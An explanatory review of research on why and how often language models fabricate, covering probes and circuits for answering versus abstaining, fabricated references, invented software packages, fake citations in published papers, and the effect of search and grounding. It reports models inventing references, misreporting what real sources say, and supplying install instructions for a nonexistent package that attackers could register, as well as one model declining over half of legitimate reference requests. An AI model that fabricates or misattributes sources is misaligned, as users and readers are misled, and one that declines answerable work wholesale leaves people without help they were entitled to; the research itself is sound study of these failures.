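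These results count against the idea that one feature determines whether the model answers or declines, though they don't refute the familiarity account. The same doubt applies to the Claude study, whose interventions also needed unusually strong activity.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) supports the same conclusion with experiments on four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. From the fifth layer onward, a readout along one direction in the models' activations perfectly separated invented names from real ones. Pushing the activations along that direction barely changed the models' behaviour, and made fabrication worse. The paper attributes this to the output stage, where a tendency to copy the name outweighs the signal that the name is fake. Rotating the direction 15 degrees towards one that does control refusal raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test.

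### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable, and saying so

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied a similar gap in mathematics. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. When asked for the number of licence plates whose two letters must be both different and the same, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

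For each of seven models, the researchers trained two probes on activity recorded while the model wrote its solution. A knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was really unsolvable. A verbalization probe predicted whether the response treated it as unsolvable, as judged by another language model. On the licence-plate problem, the verbalization probe matched the response by indicating "solved", but the knowledge probe indicated "unsolvable".

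The usual score for such probes is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The knowledge probes scored between 0.66 and 0.87 and the verbalization probes between 0.83 and 0.94. The two kinds of probe relied on different directions in the models' activity, and their outputs agreed less when a model fabricated a solution than when it abstained.

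Each model then received prompts with increasingly strong hints. The standard prompt asked only for a step-by-step solution. The "aware" prompt allowed the model to declare the problem unsolvable, and the "biased" prompt added that the problem was highly likely to be unsolvable. The "conditioned" prompt, used only on unsolvable problems, also explained why. Models abstained more often on unsolvable problems with each stronger hint, while still rarely abstaining on solvable ones.

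The table shows how often each probe's prediction changed on unsolvable problems compared with the standard prompt, for three of the models.

| Model | Prompt | Only verbalization changed | Only knowledge changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Aware | 34.6% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biased | 55.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Aware | 31.0% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Biased | 40.0% | 10.0% | 15.7% |
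| Llama 3.1 8B | Aware | 18.9% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biased | 35.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that fabrication arises mainly in verbalization. The timing of the signals in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, is consistent with this. The knowledge signal was present from the start and stayed fairly flat, while the verbalization signal grew and was strongest in the final answer.

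The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment's design favours it. "Knowledge" here means the correct label, so the probe may detect traces of the editing that the model doesn't use. The researchers also trained each probe on all the prompting conditions together. A problem's true status is the same under every prompt, so training taught the knowledge probe to ignore the hints, whereas the verbalization labels changed whenever the responses did. This difference in labels would by itself produce some of the difference in the table. Even so, the knowledge probe's prediction for Llama changed in about 30% of cases under the biased prompt, including cases where both probes' predictions changed.

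In Qwen3-4B, steering along the two directions increased abstention on unsolvable problems, but at high strengths it also raised abstention on solvable ones from 1% to roughly 60–80%. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated "unsolvable" avoided most of that increase. In Gemma and Llama, steering shifted the internal signals but had no detectable effect on abstention, so their probes may detect signals that don't drive the decision.

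Other tests of unanswerable questions also find that the effect varies by model. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for recognising such questions can change a model's behaviour. Its main causal evidence comes from Mistral-7B. Across 16 models, the effect was weakest on factual questions. The direction was almost unrelated to the one for refusing harmful requests, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily make it better at admitting ignorance.

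### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

A model given a leaflet with no founding year faces a similar choice between answering and declining. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used three datasets. The first had general questions with no definite answer, the second supplied a passage that didn't answer the question, and the third supplied a set of documents with a necessary one removed.

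They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. The margin is

Δ = (highest score of any token that starts an answer) − (highest score of any token that starts an abstention)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the researchers could split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward layers.

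The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.81, so the models' activity carried some information about which questions had answers. On average, though, 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin. This supports both explanations for the guessing on SimpleQA, because the signal is imperfect and the models don't act on it often enough.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains by attaching an adjustable gate to each one and training the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. Typically, about 5% of components mattered most. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. Even when a model eventually abstained, it favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of its layers.

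On this account, the correction is often too late and too weak. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold didn't eliminate wrongful answers.

The components that favoured answering also help the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so dividing the components into two opposing groups is too simple. Removing the ones that favoured answering damages that ability, and it mostly made the models answer more, when simple opposition would have made them abstain more. It turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions.

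A small classifier that read this circuit's activity was correct about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with about 69% for the models' own margins. Using the same number of randomly selected components from outside the circuit also gave about 69%, which suggests the circuit carries information that is only partly reflected in the model's final preference. The classifier also cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%, a better trade-off than amplification. The larger model in a family generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, so the error rates may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

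### When the passage contains the answer

A model can also fabricate when the passage has the information it needs. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that some attention heads, which copy information from the passage, compete with later feed-forward layers, which add knowledge stored in the model's parameters. If the leaflet gives 1958, the copying heads should favour 1958, but the later layers may push towards 1936.

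Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and responses that people had checked against accurate, relevant documents. To measure how much the model used the passage, they took the 10% of passage tokens that an attention head weighted most heavily and compared their average internal representation with that of the token being written. High similarity suggested that the model was using that part of the passage. To measure parametric knowledge, they converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities before and after each feed-forward layer. A large change suggested that the layer had added a lot of stored knowledge. They describe both scores as proxies, and a layer can change a prediction for other reasons.

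Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher passage-use scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers changed the predictions more in hallucinated responses. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases examined, according to GPT-4o, the heads attended to the part of the document that the response contradicted. In most of these cases, therefore, the model found the relevant information but lost it before producing the response.

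Sun and colleagues tested for causation by scrambling the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplying the output of five later feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the model's predictions of truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby components did, so these components matter for truthful text. But a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, so Che and Li's objection to steering also applies here.

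A more practical test used the scores while the model was writing. Whenever they indicated a likely hallucination, the software strengthened the copying heads and weakened the later feed-forward layers. GPT-4o judged that the resulting responses contained somewhat fewer hallucinations than those of unmodified Llama models. For detecting hallucinations, the method's best AUROC on the main dataset was between 0.75 and 0.82 across three Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which is useful but leaves many errors.

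Later detectors build on the same idea without settling whether it is right. *LUMINA* (2025) presents it as a conjecture that holds when the passage contains enough information to answer. *InterpDetect* (2025) adopts the *ReDeEP* account but cites evidence of the opposite bias, that models rely too heavily on the passage even when their own knowledge would help. Strengthening the copying heads would help a model report 1958 from a correct leaflet, but would make it more likely to repeat 1985 from a misprinted one.

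## How often do models fabricate from memory alone?

A bibliographic reference is hard to produce from memory, because the title, authors, journal, year and identifier must all be right, but it is easy to check. Topaz and colleagues cut one reference out of each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it in full. The answer had to include either the paper's identifier in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, or its DOI, the permanent code that publishers give a paper. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. Repeated runs with two wordings of the prompt produced 24,518 usable responses.

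A script compared every title with PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and a person reviewed any title at least 90% similar to a real one. A response counted as fabricated if its title matched no paper. The scoring used no language model, so judge-model errors don't affect these figures.

The models fabricated in 55.4% of responses. They named a real paper with a working identifier in 30.9%, named a real paper without one in 12.0%, and declined in 1.7%. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, had the highest fabrication rate, 98.4%, and never produced a verifiable reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%.

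The five models released in 2026 had a pooled fabrication rate of 35.3%. Mistral Small accounts for about half of their fabrications, and without it the rate would be about 24%. The table shows these five models and four others. The fabrication rate among answered prompts is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Released | Fabricated, all responses | Declined | Fabricated, answered only | Author list correct, verifiable references |
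|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% | 68.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 40.2% | 0.2% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Mistral Small | Mar 2026 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% | 28.7% |
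| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 50.6% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 61.3% | 53.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has a low fabrication rate because it often declined to answer, which Claude Opus 4.6, released three months earlier, hardly ever did. Opus 4.8 fabricated in 8 percentage points fewer of its responses, but it gave a verifiable reference in only 34.8% of them, against 77.6% for Opus 4.6. It gave about five fewer good references for each fabrication it avoided. Its caution also seems poorly targeted, because the share of its remaining answers that were fake was slightly higher than for Opus 4.6. That share should have been lower if it had declined mainly where it would have been wrong. The comparison is rough, because the two models may also differ in what they know, and the researchers sampled Opus 4.8 less than half as often.

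For every developer with models of different sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, the rate rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. Whether a model's weights were public mattered less than size. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, fabricated less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models, while OpenAI's two open models fabricated in 78.6% and 89.2% of responses.

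### Real papers with invented authors

A reference to a real paper can still contain fabricated details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same share of references that were verifiable, but Sonnet got the author list right in only 28.7% of its verifiable references. Across all verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, so nearly all the errors were in the author lists.

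The statistical account of pretraining may explain why models usually keep the real first author and invent the rest, though Topaz and colleagues did not test this explanation. Other papers often cite a work by its first author's name and "et al.", so the first author's name would appear in training text far more often than the co-authors' names. A model that has learned only the first author's name still has to continue the list with something that looks like a name.

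Models also gave real titles the wrong identifiers. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Another paired a real immunotherapy title with the identifier of an economics paper. The researchers classed these as partial matches, so the 55.4% excludes them. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field the researchers checked. For the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 54.6%.

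The researchers did not check whether the cited paper supported the passage, so a model could score well in this test by naming a real but irrelevant paper.

### A re-test that found almost no fake references

A second study points almost the other way. Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University studied how long published claims about language models stay true, and put an interactive paper online on 2 November 2026. Turner (2026) describes the paper in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*. Queen and Zou chose 50 widely cited findings published between late 2022 and late 2025 and gave the prompts behind them to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, according to *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

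Queen and Zou, as quoted by Turner, say that within 15 months of publication, most of the claims they tested no longer held or had become much weaker. UA.News reports that nearly half of the findings had mostly disappeared after an average of about 16 months. Both can be true because the first statement also counts effects that only weakened. A few tendencies, including approving of what users prefer, had grown stronger.

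The high rate of fake references was among the earlier findings that weakened with newer models. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that 55% of the citations from the ChatGPT of that time were fabricated. Given the same prompts, the newest models fabricated almost none. Turner describes the rate for current frontier models as "at or approaching zero".

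Reusing the old prompts makes the comparison over time fair, since only the model changes. The prompts and the criticism of ChatGPT's answers had been public for years, though, so developers may have trained their models against this particular failure. Nothing shows that they did, but a low fabrication rate on a well-known test is weaker evidence about other requests. The re-test also hasn't been peer reviewed.

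### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is the task. Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, which left it free to choose its references. A model with that freedom can stick to famous papers, which appear hundreds of times in its training text. Topaz and colleagues left a gap after a particular claim, so the model had to find a reference that fitted that claim, however obscure.

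Results from an older model partly test this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same generation as the ChatGPT that fabricated 55% of its citations, fabricated in 61.2% of responses when it had to fill a specific gap. Free choice therefore seems to have helped models of that generation only a little, though the two tests also differ in topics and scoring. Newer models may benefit more, because they can recall more papers accurately and may be better at identifying which ones, but this is conjecture.

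The choice of passages may also have made the gap-filling test harder. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print, so there was no original paper to recall. A model could still avoid a fabrication by naming any real paper, but the surrounding sentence may describe a finding that no real paper reports, which would make the model more likely to invent a matching title. Comparing fabrication rates between these passages and the 19 with real references would help test this idea. The researchers did check that differences in the mix of passages between models had little effect on the results, but that check doesn't address whether the passages with fabricated references were harder.

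The models mostly made up new fakes rather than repeating the printed ones. The titles in their answers had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the original fabricated titles, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the answers almost never shared the original's identifier.

The script classed a response as fabricated on the title alone, so requiring an identifier can't have raised the fabrication rate through the scoring. But requiring a complete entry may have made the models less likely to answer "I can't recall one". Topaz and colleagues accept that rates in ordinary use may differ.

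Finally, the two studies tested different models. The newest model in the biomedical study came out in May 2026, while Queen and Zou's set extends to late 2026. Progress between models could account for part of the gap, but GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the earlier study, still fabricated in 14.5% of its responses. Progress could explain the whole gap only if that rate had fallen almost to zero within a few months. Giving both sets of prompts to the same models would show how much each explanation contributes. Until someone does that, the results fit the view that the best current models rarely invent references when they can pick their own, but do so more often when they must find one for a specific claim.

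### Short factual questions

A reference combines several facts, while each question in tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience covers only one. Most of these questions have a known answer, so the tests also measure how many facts a model can recall. This makes any "hallucination rate" ambiguous, because a model can give few wrong answers either by recalling more facts or by declining to answer more often.

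AA-Omniscience tries to separate the two by leaving fully right answers out of the calculation. With W for wrong answers, P for partly right ones and A for abstentions, its hallucination rate is

W / (W + P + A)

A model that always answers, and is never partly right, scores 100% unless it gets every question right.

The table applies the formula to results from two other tests. Kalai and colleagues obtained the SimpleQA figures in February 2026 with no scoring rule in the prompt, and rounding may affect them slightly. For the biomedical references, "right" means verifiable and "partly right" means a real title without a working identifier.

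| Test and model | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Declined | AA-Omniscience formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | n/a | 28% | 1% | about 97% |
| SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | n/a | 30% | 33% | about 48% |
| References, Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 0.3% | about 83% |
| References, Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 52.1% | about 16% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered far more SimpleQA questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.5, but its rate by this formula is twice as high because it declined only about one question in a hundred. The two models gave almost the same number of wrong answers, because Gemini's additional correct answers offset how rarely it declined. On a subject where Gemini could answer fewer questions correctly, declining so rarely would produce more wrong answers.

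The formula is therefore useful for judging whether a model admits ignorance, but it is a poor guide to how many errors a user will see. A rate of 97%, for example, does not mean that 97% of the answers are false.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers often ask models for code that uses packages, which are ready-made pieces of software distributed through a public registry. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that were impossible to fulfil as stated and 91 similar requests that were possible, then tested 17 open-weight models on all of them. Some of the impossible requests named a package that has never existed, and others asked for something that mathematics rules out.

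Claude Opus 4.6 judged the 6,137 responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample. The models fabricated code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In most of the rest, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. The 54% includes responses that warned the package might not exist but used it anyway. About two thirds of the fabricated responses, or roughly 36% of all responses to impossible requests, had no caveat.

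In one prompt, the user was on a deadline and needed the JavaScript package "dotenv-vault-lite", which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, replied with an install command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this prompt. Such answers enable an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, in which an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, so that anyone who follows the model's instructions installs it.

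Larger models did better, but the improvement depended on the kind of request.

| Size of model | Mathematically or logically impossible | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The pretraining account would predict this pattern. Textbooks state that certain problems have no solution, and a larger model can learn more of these statements. Hardly any text states that a package called "serde_ultra" was never published, so a model has to infer this from the name's absence in its training data, and many real package names are almost as rare. The same reasoning may explain why the models fabricated on 94% of requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages but only 33% for nonexistent Java interfaces. JavaScript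 programmers publish vast numbers of small packages, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence that a package doesn't exist. Dasu and colleagues report the difference but did not test any explanation for it.

The models spotted obvious flaws much more easily. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, they fabricated only 14% of the time.

In most of the benchmark's requests, the user supplies the fake package name, so the benchmark mainly tests how models handle false premises. These percentages therefore don't measure how often a model invents a package on its own. The solvable requests are closer to neutral use, and the models invented something in 5% of their responses to them. In some of these responses, the package was real but the model made up one of its functions. The rate ranged from zero for several models to 16% for CodeLlama 7B, a 2023 model. The study also left out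 the proprietary models that many programmers use, so its figures don't describe the most capable current models.

### Fake references in published papers

Audits of the literature show how many fabricated references authors let into print. In May 2026, Topaz and four of his co-authors on the 26-model study published an audit in *The Lancet* of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to *AI hallucinations in research, legal filings, and books are growing*, those papers contained 97 million references, and the team found more than 4,000 fabricated ones in nearly 3,000 papers, or roughly one in every 24,000 references. Fabricated references can cluster, however. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

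The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives one paper in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. The twelvefold rise that news reports mention appears to count references instead of papers. Many of the fabricated references are in review articles, which, The Decoder notes, can shape clinical guidelines.

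Computer science shows a similar trend, but with higher rates. A 2026 Nature feature, quoted by Boing Boing, describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three conferences. In 2025, 2.6% of the papers had at least one potentially hallucinated citation, up from about 0.3% in 2024. A separate analysis of four other conferences put the share at 2–6%, but it also counted references with reworded titles. Because studies differ in what they count as fake, it isn't safe to conclude that fabricated citations are ten times as common in computer science as in medicine.

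This rise need not conflict with Queen and Zou's result, because the number of fakes in print depends on how many references authors take from models, how often the models fabricate and how many fakes get past the authors and reviewers. Suppose authors take 1,000 references in one year from models that fabricate 55% of the time, and 20,000 three years later from models that fabricate 5% of the time. The number of fakes among them would rise from 550 to 1,000, even though the fabrication rate fell by a factor of eleven.

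Use of language models has grown. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of being written with a language model's help. Some authors use older models, and small, cheap models have some of the highest fabrication rates. Papers also take months to appear, so those from early 2026 partly reflect the models of 2025. According to UA.News, Topaz thinks wider use, including use of older models, probably explains the rise in fabricated references. Authors may also check references less carefully as models become more reliable, but the audits don't measure that.

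The link between fake references and language models is an inference, though a reasonable one. Topaz said the rise in fake references went "vertical" in 2024, after AI tools had spread in research. *AI hallucinations in research, legal filings, and books are growing* notes that not all of the fakes came from AI. People invented and miscopied references long before chatbots existed.

An audit also can't recover the prompt. The author may have asked a chatbot for a reference from memory, used one that could search the web, or pasted in a correct bibliography for the model to tidy. Cabanac, the researcher whose case opens the Nature feature, found a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. It gave the journal as *Nature*, where the work had never appeared, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A model could have produced that entry from a vague memory of the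 preprint, or by garbling an accurate reference it had been given.

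## How far does search or a supplied document lower the rate?

To isolate the effect of search on fabrication, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without search, changing nothing else, and score both sets of answers the same way. We can't tell whether a web search would have prevented a fake reference that appeared in print, because nobody reran the request with search on. Comparisons between products don't isolate the effect either. Suppose a legal chatbot with a case database fabricates in 20% of its answers, and a general chatbot without one fabricates in 40%. The database may explain the difference, but so may a stronger model, easier questions or more frequent refusals to answer.

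### The same questions, with and without search

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *HalluHard* on two strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions came from papers published up to 2023, so the models had probably seen those papers in training. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had 5 to 30.

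Each conversation had three turns. After the model answered the opening question, a second language model played the user and asked two follow-ups, reading the conversation so far before each one. Every question came with an instruction to back factual claims with citations. This makes the claims checkable, but a model without search has to cite from memory, which is hard.

A language model extracted individual claims and their citations from the non-coding answers. For each claim, the software searched the web up to five times, opened the most promising pages and PDFs, and kept about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then checked whether the cited source existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as hallucinated. For coding, the judge read the whole response and flagged it if the code installed, imported or called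 anything that doesn't exist.

To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and sampled five claims per response, which gave at most 1,500 claims per field. For coding, they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 responses. The table shows the share of claims (or responses, for coding) that the judge counted as hallucinated.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
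|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT's by a little under a third, but the effect varied widely by field. Both models improved a lot on research papers and medical guidelines, while search had no measurable effect for GPT on legal questions or for Claude on coding. The rates in those two cases rose slightly, but the increases are within sampling error. GPT-5.2's legal rate also moved by several points when the researchers changed only how much the model reasoned before answering. It was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so a two-point difference is weak evidence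 of a real change.

Reasoning mattered more than search on the legal questions, possibly because a bar exam question tests whether the model can apply a rule to a set of facts, and search helps it find the rule but not apply it. With reasoning off and no search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its legal claims.

### Fake sources and misreported sources

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. With search, the share of Claude's claims whose source didn't exist, or wasn't as described, fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT, the first figure fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and the second from 73.8% to 51.6%.

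These two measures overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the claims with nonexistent sources from all hallucinated claims leaves those with a real source that doesn't support them.

| Research questions | Bad source | Real source, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
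| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Nearly all of GPT's improvement with search came from eliminating bad sources. It misreported real sources in about 47% of its claims without search and about 46% with it, while Claude's rate of misreporting real sources fell by half with search.

A search result shows a paper's title, authors and perhaps an abstract, which is enough to cite the paper correctly, but the details are in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and according to Fan and colleagues, the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. In their example of the resulting error, a model gave the right citation for a claim about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. Its designers actually required answers that don't change over time.

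The researchers also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. They think this probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, Claude's rate is lower partly because it chose sources that are easy to open and read, and it might not serve a user who wants details from the original papers any better than GPT would.

Most users would find the remaining errors harder to catch than the ones search removed. A fake title is easy to look up, but someone has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't contain a claim. The two students who tested the judge needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims by hand.

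In that check, the judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source was right and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The sample was only ten responses, all to research questions, so the unsupported-claim rates could be off by several points. Nobody measured the judge's accuracy on legal or medical questions. The same judge scored the answers with and without search, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

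HalluHard also counts a true statement as hallucinated if the model cites a real paper that is the wrong source for it, so the claims it marks as hallucinated can include true ones.

### Errors that stay in the conversation

Outside coding, the hallucination rate tended to rise from one turn to the next. After the first turn, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers, so a fabricated source can become part of the "evidence". Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, which the researchers attribute to the questions becoming narrower. For example, a user might first ask for a whole program and later for a fix to one function.

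Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. Some were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. This fits the evidence from models' internal workings that a faintly familiar name can suppress a refusal. The same effect may matter for search, though none of these experiments tested that. A chatbot usually decides for itself when to look something up, and if it relies on the same sense of familiarity, it could skip the search on obscure subjects, where its memory is least reliable.

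### Questions with short answers

Search works much better when a question has one short answer that some web page states outright. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. GPT-5 without search got 49% right in the February 2026 experiment on scoring rules. The two runs used different settings, so the 46-point difference is only a rough measure of what search adds. The answer key has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so a score of 95.1% leaves almost no room for improvement.

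At the other extreme, a model that already knows the subject makes few errors for search to remove. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 reports a hallucination rate of around 1% without browsing on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, provides a third comparison of models with and without search. It includes questions that take two steps to answer because a name has been replaced with a description. For example, "What is John Lennon's birthplace?" becomes a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Searching for the question as worded may not find the answer, so the model has to work out what to look up first. The Gemini models available when the test was built got 30% of these questions right without search and 38% with it. Those models were weaker than current ones, and the paper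 reports the figures only as a check on how hard the questions were.

The finished leaderboard has separate tests for memory and for search. The memory test has 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and five open models had failed all of them. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of them two-step, and leaves out any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Every model uses the same search engine. The table shows the published share of questions each model declined and the share it got wrong, calculated by subtraction.

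| Model | Memory test: wrong | Memory test: declined | Search test: wrong | Search test: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.5% | 14.0% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 | 31.0% | 13.3% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.2% | 1.4% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.4% | 67.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

The two halves of the table use different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of search. Comparing models within each half is sounder. When models answered from memory, the share of wrong answers ranged from 16% to 56%. With search it ranged only from 10% to 13%, so search may remove much of the disadvantage of a model that knows little or guesses too readily.

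Search can also help a model answer more questions. GPT-5 mini gave few wrong answers from memory because it declined two-thirds of the questions. With search, it answered far more of them, and 87.5% of its answers were right. For a cautious model, the main benefit of search may therefore be more correct answers rather than fewer fabrications. A fabrication rate alone would not show that benefit.

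Scores have risen a little since. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests, with 85.56% right on search and 78.93% on memory, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro had scored 83.8% on search and 76.4% on memory.

### Staying within a supplied text

Search can fail because the model never finds the right page. Other tests remove that problem by putting the text in the prompt. In the grounding part of Google's leaderboard, the model gets a document of up to about 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only that document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check the response. A single unsupported claim makes it fail. A response also fails if it avoids the request, for example by saying only that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell.

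In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 74.2% of the prompts in the grounding test, GPT-5 on 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro on 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 62.1%. OpenAI's o3 passed on only 36.2%, although it did well on the search test. Knowing more facts doesn't appear to make a model stick to a document either. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory test but 5 points lower on grounding.

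GPT-5's 30% failure rate on answers about a document overstates how often it fabricates, because some of the failures are evasive answers and the judges are too strict. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The counts here are calculated from the precision and recall they report. People found 68 of the responses unsupported. As a judge, GPT-5 flagged 115, but people had accepted 69 of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75, of which people had accepted 42. By the human standard, more than half of each judge's objections were false alarms, though each judge also missed some responses that people had rejected.

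Vectara, a company that sells document search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard for summaries written by language models. The current version, launched in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles on law, medicine, finance and other subjects, some of them 32,000 tokens long. Vectara instructs each model to summarise using only the passage, to infer nothing and to keep to 20% of the original length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model may reply with a set sentence saying so. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

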